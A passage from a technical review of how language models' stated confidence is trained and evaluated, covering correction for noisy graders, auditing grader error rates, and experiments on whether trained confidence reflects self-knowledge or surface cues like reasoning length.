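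El Mansouri and colleagues used this correction in reinforcement learning. They set aside 20% of the training questions, estimated a and b from answers known to be right or wrong, and used the corrected verdicts on the rest. With AceMath-7B-RM as the grader, a small Llama model reached 59.2% accuracy on GSM8K with the correction and 52.5% without it.

The correction changes less for a correctness reward than this result suggests. Subtracting the group mean removes *a* from the formula, so if the same pair of rates applies to every question, the correction only multiplies every advantage by the same number. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model, but doesn't change which answers the reward favours.

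El Mansouri and colleagues note that standard GRPO cancels even this effect when it divides by the standard deviation, so they also estimate what the standard deviation would be without noise. In one comparison, the full method raised accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1%. The correction that should have had no effect after the division lowered accuracy to 72.8%, so differences between runs may be as large as the gain.

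A confidence reward is different, because there the correction changes the best behaviour. RLCR's reward can be rewritten as 2qv − q², which gives the same values as the original formula when v is 0 or 1. Replacing v with u gives

corrected reward = 2qu − q²

The average of u is p, so the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², the same as with a perfect grader. Without the rewriting, putting u directly into the original formula, u − (q − u)², would still make q = p the best report, but the squared u would add a penalty that grows with p. In the example, a deliberate mistake would then earn more than any attempt with less than about a 6% chance of success. The experiments on noisy rewards did not test either version.

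The correction makes individual rewards noisier when the grader is poor. With RM-Mistral-7B's error rates, an acceptance counts as 1.98 and a rejection as −2.24. Small errors in the estimated rates also have large effects. A simpler option is to train as usual and convert the stated confidence q afterwards with p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b). This turns 81.5% back into 90%, provided that training has reached the best q. Estimating b as 0.05 instead of 0.10 would give 85%.

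Cai and colleagues tested two corrections, one that needs both of the grader's error rates and one that needs only b, the rate at which it rejects correct answers. To estimate b during training, they had a small language model recheck answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy with real graders was 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than with the ordinary rule-based reward. The correction that needs only b failed on labels copied from the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. A single pair of rates can't describe a grader that accepts one particular wrong answer.

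### Estimating error rates and auditing the labels

Graders' error rates can sometimes be estimated without any correct labels. Hanada and Futami show that three graders are enough if their errors are independent given the true label, because the pattern of agreement among them then determines each one's error rates. Two graders are enough if the questions also fall into two groups with different shares of right answers. Model judges that share misconceptions violate the independence assumption. If three judges all wrongly accepted "Sydney", their agreement would make them look more reliable.

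Detecting shared errors requires labels from a better source, such as experts who check answers against current references. A small sample of these labels can be enough. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a corrected ECE that needs only the average rate of label errors in each confidence bin. By checking 200 randomly chosen answers with a stated confidence of about 90%, experts could estimate the true accuracy of all such answers to within about four percentage points.

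An audit of the grader has to sample accepted answers as well as rejected ones, because checking only rejections can't reveal misconceptions that the grader accepts. The sample should also come from the trained model's own outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring how often the grader accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones at both the start and end of training, because a grader that was accurate on the original model's answers may not be accurate on those that training has selected. An overall average can hide a rare misconception, so the audit should also sample separately from subjects where popular belief or an old answer key is likely to be wrong.

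## What a trained confidence score tracks

An audit with reliable labels can show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but not what determines the confidence. A well-calibrated score may depend on the model's own state, or on features that any reader could see, such as the subject of the question. The difference matters most on unfamiliar questions, where a learned association between such features and accuracy may no longer hold.

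### Predicting accuracy before answering

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic. The models saw each question and its options, then gave a confidence score without first answering or reasoning.

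Yax and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters and a linear probe on the final layer to predict the original model's success probability p, which is the probability it gives to the correct option. They used a squared-error loss, and the probe's output is the confidence score. On test questions from topics that were not in the training data, the confidence that the models stated in words before training had a correlation of 0.04 with p, while the probe's confidence after training had a correlation of 0.73.

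To find out what the models had learned, they compared p with a second quantity, output consistency:

output consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities / ln(number of options)

It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Unlike p, it doesn't depend on which option is correct. The table shows three cases with four options.

| Option probabilities | p | Output consistency |
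|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% on the correct option, the rest spread evenly | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 90% on one wrong option, the rest spread evenly | 0.03 | 0.69 |

A confidence that follows p should be low in the last case, while one that follows consistency should be as high as in the second case. To measure which one confidence followed, Yax and colleagues subtracted its correlation with consistency from its correlation with p. A positive difference means that confidence follows p more closely.

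| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | New topics from the same set | −0.12 |
| Arithmetic | A new category of arithmetic | +0.27 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |

For Qwen3.5-9B on medicine, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with p. On arithmetic, it was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with p.

The likely reason is how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test used multiplication by a single digit, and the training data included addition of similar numbers and harder multiplication. The medical test covered subjects that were not in the training data, such as ophthalmology. Across all 38,581 test questions, confidence was closer to p on questions that resembled the training data and closer to consistency on the others.

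Early in training on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the models' confidence tracked consistency on all questions. Later, it tracked p almost perfectly on the training questions but still tracked consistency on questions about new topics. The models had apparently memorized which training questions they get wrong.

The probe might have been reading the answer probabilities, which the model computes from its final layer. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a probe halfway through the network. The overall correlation with p fell to 0.55, but confidence on academic and medical questions still followed consistency. On arithmetic, the difference fell from +0.27 to +0.02, so confidence seems to depend on later layers to follow p.

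Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, because the model reads a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to the knowledge of an observer who has watched the model answer similar questions. Another possible explanation for the arithmetic result is that the trained network, after 108,000 training questions, became better at arithmetic than the original model whose answers it was judging. To predict a p near zero on a confident error, it must in effect recognize that the favoured option is wrong.

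### Errors the model makes confidently

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, and it was high for many questions with p near zero. This overconfidence is hard to avoid because a model that favours a wrong option usually has no sign that it is wrong.

Such a model can still be calibrated. Suppose it gives 90% to one option on each of 100 questions, and that option is correct on 80 of them. If the model can't distinguish those 80 from the other 20, its best prediction is the average p, about 73%. This figure is right for the group, but it is the same for the 20 errors as for the other 80 questions. Calibration training can therefore lower confidence on the whole group without identifying any of the errors.

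The same limit applies after training with a majority-vote reward. If the reward makes a model repeat its wrong answers, a confidence score that tracks consistency will rise for those answers.

These experiments used fairly small models and trained them towards a known p instead of rewarding each answer, so it is an inference that methods such as RLCR teach the same thing. Some evidence also suggests that stated confidence can contain information that agreement between samples does not. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used 100 trivia questions to test two models that had no confidence training. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. For six of the 17 errors, all three samples agreed with the wrong answer. This is only weak evidence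 because there were so few errors and samples.

### Different confidences for the same answer

If a model's stated confidence reflects a stable internal state, it should not change much when the answer stays the same. But in the Llama model that Yu and colleagues trained with RLCR, confidence varied between rollouts with the same meaning and did not track how many rollouts agreed. Even when the answer was fixed, the model assigned substantial probability to several confidence values. Yu and colleagues conclude that such training calibrates "a reporting interface rather than the model's underlying uncertainty over answer meanings".

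Damani and colleagues found mostly small differences when they fixed the solution and resampled only the analysis and confidence. Both results can hold because the variation has two parts:

total variance = average variance for a fixed solution + variance between solutions

Damani and colleagues measured only how much the stated confidence varies for the same solution, while comparing different responses also includes variation between solutions. Suppose the model recalls in one solution that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, then states 88% or 92% confidence. In another solution, it guesses Canberra and states 48% or 52%. The standard deviation is 2 points for each solution but about 20 points for the two together.

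This doesn't explain the variation that Yu and colleagues found for a single fixed answer. But a model can give two confidence values substantial probability without varying much. If it states 70% half the time and 80% the other half, the standard deviation is only 5 points. The two experiments also used different models and training data.

The cost of such variation is easy to calculate. If several rollouts give the same answer, with a = 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and their confidences have the mean m, then

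average Brier score = (m − a)² + variance of the confidences

If a model's confidence varies across analyses with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that variation adds 0.04 to the Brier score. A standard deviation of 5 points adds only 0.0025. This fits Damani and colleagues' finding that averaging the confidences from several analyses modestly improved the Brier score.

Some variation is reasonable, because each rollout contains only its own reasoning, and a solution with better evidence deserves higher confidence. Variation with the wording of the request is harder to defend. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, it changed by 4 to 8 points on average. With a threshold of 80%, these changes reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions to accept an answer.

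*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) attributes part of the problem to sampling the confidence as text, which adds randomness and in practice produces only a few distinct values. Its method computes the confidence from the probabilities of two dedicated tokens. This removes the randomness for a fixed text, but different solutions can still produce different confidence scores.

Yu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the finding that trained confidence follows consistency, but the two experiments asked for confidence at different points. Yax and colleagues' models gave it before answering, when the probabilities of all the options were not yet settled. A model trained with RLCR gives it after writing a solution, which may already have committed the model to one answer.

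### Length, wording and type of question

A model could also earn a confidence reward by using a simple cue, such as the length of its reasoning, since models tend to write more before wrong answers. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median length for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times that for right ones on four benchmarks, though the two distributions overlapped a lot.

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) compared the length of a model's reasoning trace with its stated confidence on ten datasets. For each reasoning model, the average AUROCs of the two were within 2 to 3 points of each other. On TriviaQA, counting how often a 32-billion-parameter model wrote "maybe" gave an AUROC of 0.81, about the same as trace length.

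Stated confidence carries some information that length does not, however. The two correlated only loosely, and adding them together gave a better score than either alone in 110 of 120 comparisons. Both also remained informative among mathematics problems of similar difficulty. Correctness-only training with GRPO made stated confidence less informative and length more informative. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.62 to 0.56, while that of length rose from 0.56 to 0.59.

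Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes informative only after training for reasoning. Althoubi disputes this because length was just as informative on MATH-500 in models without such training. Hedge counts also largely measured length. For Qwen3-8B, the count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after Althoubi removed the effect of length. Length transferred to new benchmarks worse than any other signal in the comparison, so a confidence score that depended on it should also transfer badly.

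The models in these comparisons had no confidence training. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) reports that, after supervised training on confidence, a model's lowest-confidence answers were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's answers and often included checks of its own work. The model might lower its confidence because the text is long, or write more because it is unsure. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), suppressing or inserting phrases that express confidence substantially changed the length of the reasoning, but these changes had no consistent relationship with changes in confidence. This is evidence against length as a direct cause of changes in confidence.

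The type of question is another cue, and some training data make it very useful. In RLCR's HotpotQA experiment, two-thirds of the questions lacked at least one paragraph needed for the answer, so a model could correctly rank its confidence in many answers just by noticing that evidence was missing. This is a sensible basis for confidence, but it requires reading the passage rather than self-knowledge, and it would not help with questions that have no passage.

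### Whether another model can predict the errors

If confidence depends only on visible features of the question, another model should be able to predict it equally well. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with probes that predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. Some probes read that model's own hidden states, and others read the hidden states of a different model given the same question.

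On the full test sets, a model's own states had no reliable advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe could succeed by predicting whether the other model would be right. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. There, a model's own states gave better predictions on factual questions, by about 5%, but still had no advantage on mathematics.

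This suggests that models have a small amount of private information about which facts they can recall. The advantage grew in deeper layers, which is consistent with the model retrieving a fact as it processes the question. But most of what a probe can predict seems to be shared between models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that a predictor trained on several models' past answers also worked on models from other families, and outperformed predictors trained on those models themselves.

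Tests of other kinds of self-knowledge also disagree. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour, and each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own written explanations helped more in predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models, including stronger models.

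### Stated confidence and internal representations

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model before and after training it with the RLCR reward. Its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly to 35.8%. Reporting 35.8% confidence on every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned to distinguish some correct answers from incorrect ones.

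Guo and colleagues then examined the hidden states at the point where the model writes its confidence. Before training, these states pointed to a high number for both right and wrong answers, but after training they pointed to lower numbers for many wrong answers. The overall geometry of the model's hidden states hardly changed, and the largest changes in its predictions came at the confidence digits. They conclude that training sharpened an existing signal. That signal could still be an estimate of how hard the question looks, since a pretrained model may represent that too.

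Probes provide mixed evidence that a model has information about whether its answers are correct before confidence training. Stangel and colleagues' probe predicted correctness well, but a linear probe on the final layer of Damani and colleagues' correctness-only model had an AUROC of just 0.55 on HotpotQA. The RLCR-trained model's stated confidence reached 0.69, so RLCR must have either created new information or used some that this probe missed.

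A model's stated confidence doesn't always reflect the information in its hidden states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a lightly tuned attempt to train Qwen3-14B with an RLCR-style reward. Average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% for 437 steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. With supervised training to state a confidence derived from its hidden states, the same model had an ECE of 0.031.

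A probe and a model's stated confidence can differ in ECE merely because they use different scales. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had an ECE of 0.044, while the model's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.093. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, so they ranked the forecasts about equally well. A simple adjustment of the stated probabilities might have closed the ECE gap.

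Training can also change the model's probabilities themselves. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measured confidence from the probabilities of answer labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, with such self-evaluations in the training data, raised average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, so the training did more than rescale the probabilities. GRPO and DPO made this measure of confidence less reliable.

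Stated confidence may also track a model's commitment to its answer rather than correctness or consistency. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to show each answer to a user or withdraw it. In eight combinations of model and dataset, confidence on a ten-level scale predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher. The probabilities of the answer options showed almost no such gap in most cases.

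That could happen if the models withdrew every answer below some confidence level. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the option probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether a model withdrew its answer, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. This suggests that stated confidence partly measures how likely a model is to keep its answer. None of these models had received the confidence training described in earlier sections, so rewards for calibration might remove the gap.

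### Tests that would separate the explanations

The table lists tests for which self-knowledge and surface cues lead to different predictions.

| Test | Result if confidence reflects self-knowledge | Result if it reflects surface cues | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have another model learn to predict the first model's errors | The first model predicts its own errors better | Both do equally well | Small advantage on facts, none on mathematics (Ashuach and colleagues, with probes) |
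| Compare answers of similar length or difficulty | Confidence still separates right from wrong | Confidence loses most of its value | It kept some value at similar difficulty (Devic and colleagues, without confidence training) |
| Change the length or wording of the reasoning but not its content | Confidence stays the same | Confidence changes | No consistent effect of length (*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*) |
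| Teach the model one new fact, or remove one | Confidence changes on questions about that fact | Confidence stays the same | None of these studies ran it |

The last test would be especially informative because it keeps the question's subject, wording and apparent difficulty the same. An experimenter could teach a model trained with RLCR the answers to half of a set of obscure questions, with the parameters that produce its confidence frozen. If confidence rose only on the questions whose answers it had learned, visible features of the questions could not explain the change. Teaching it false answers as well would show whether confidence tracks the truth of an answer or only how firmly the model holds it.

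The best argument for self-knowledge is that the consistency of a model's answers is a fact about the model rather than the question. Confidence that tracks this consistency carries over to new subjects, appears early in training, and is still present when the probe reads from the middle of the network. On this view, confident errors don't count against self-knowledge, because a person who sincerely believes something false can't report the mistake either.

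The best argument that a trained confidence score tracks surface cues is that a reward for calibration reinforces any cue that predicts correctness. Many of the same questions are difficult for different models, so a model could learn which questions look hard without examining its own state. Output consistency may also be predictable in this way. Yax and colleagues did not test whether one of their ten models could predict another's consistency as accurately as its own. If it could, the transfer to new subjects would be much weaker evidence of self-knowledge.
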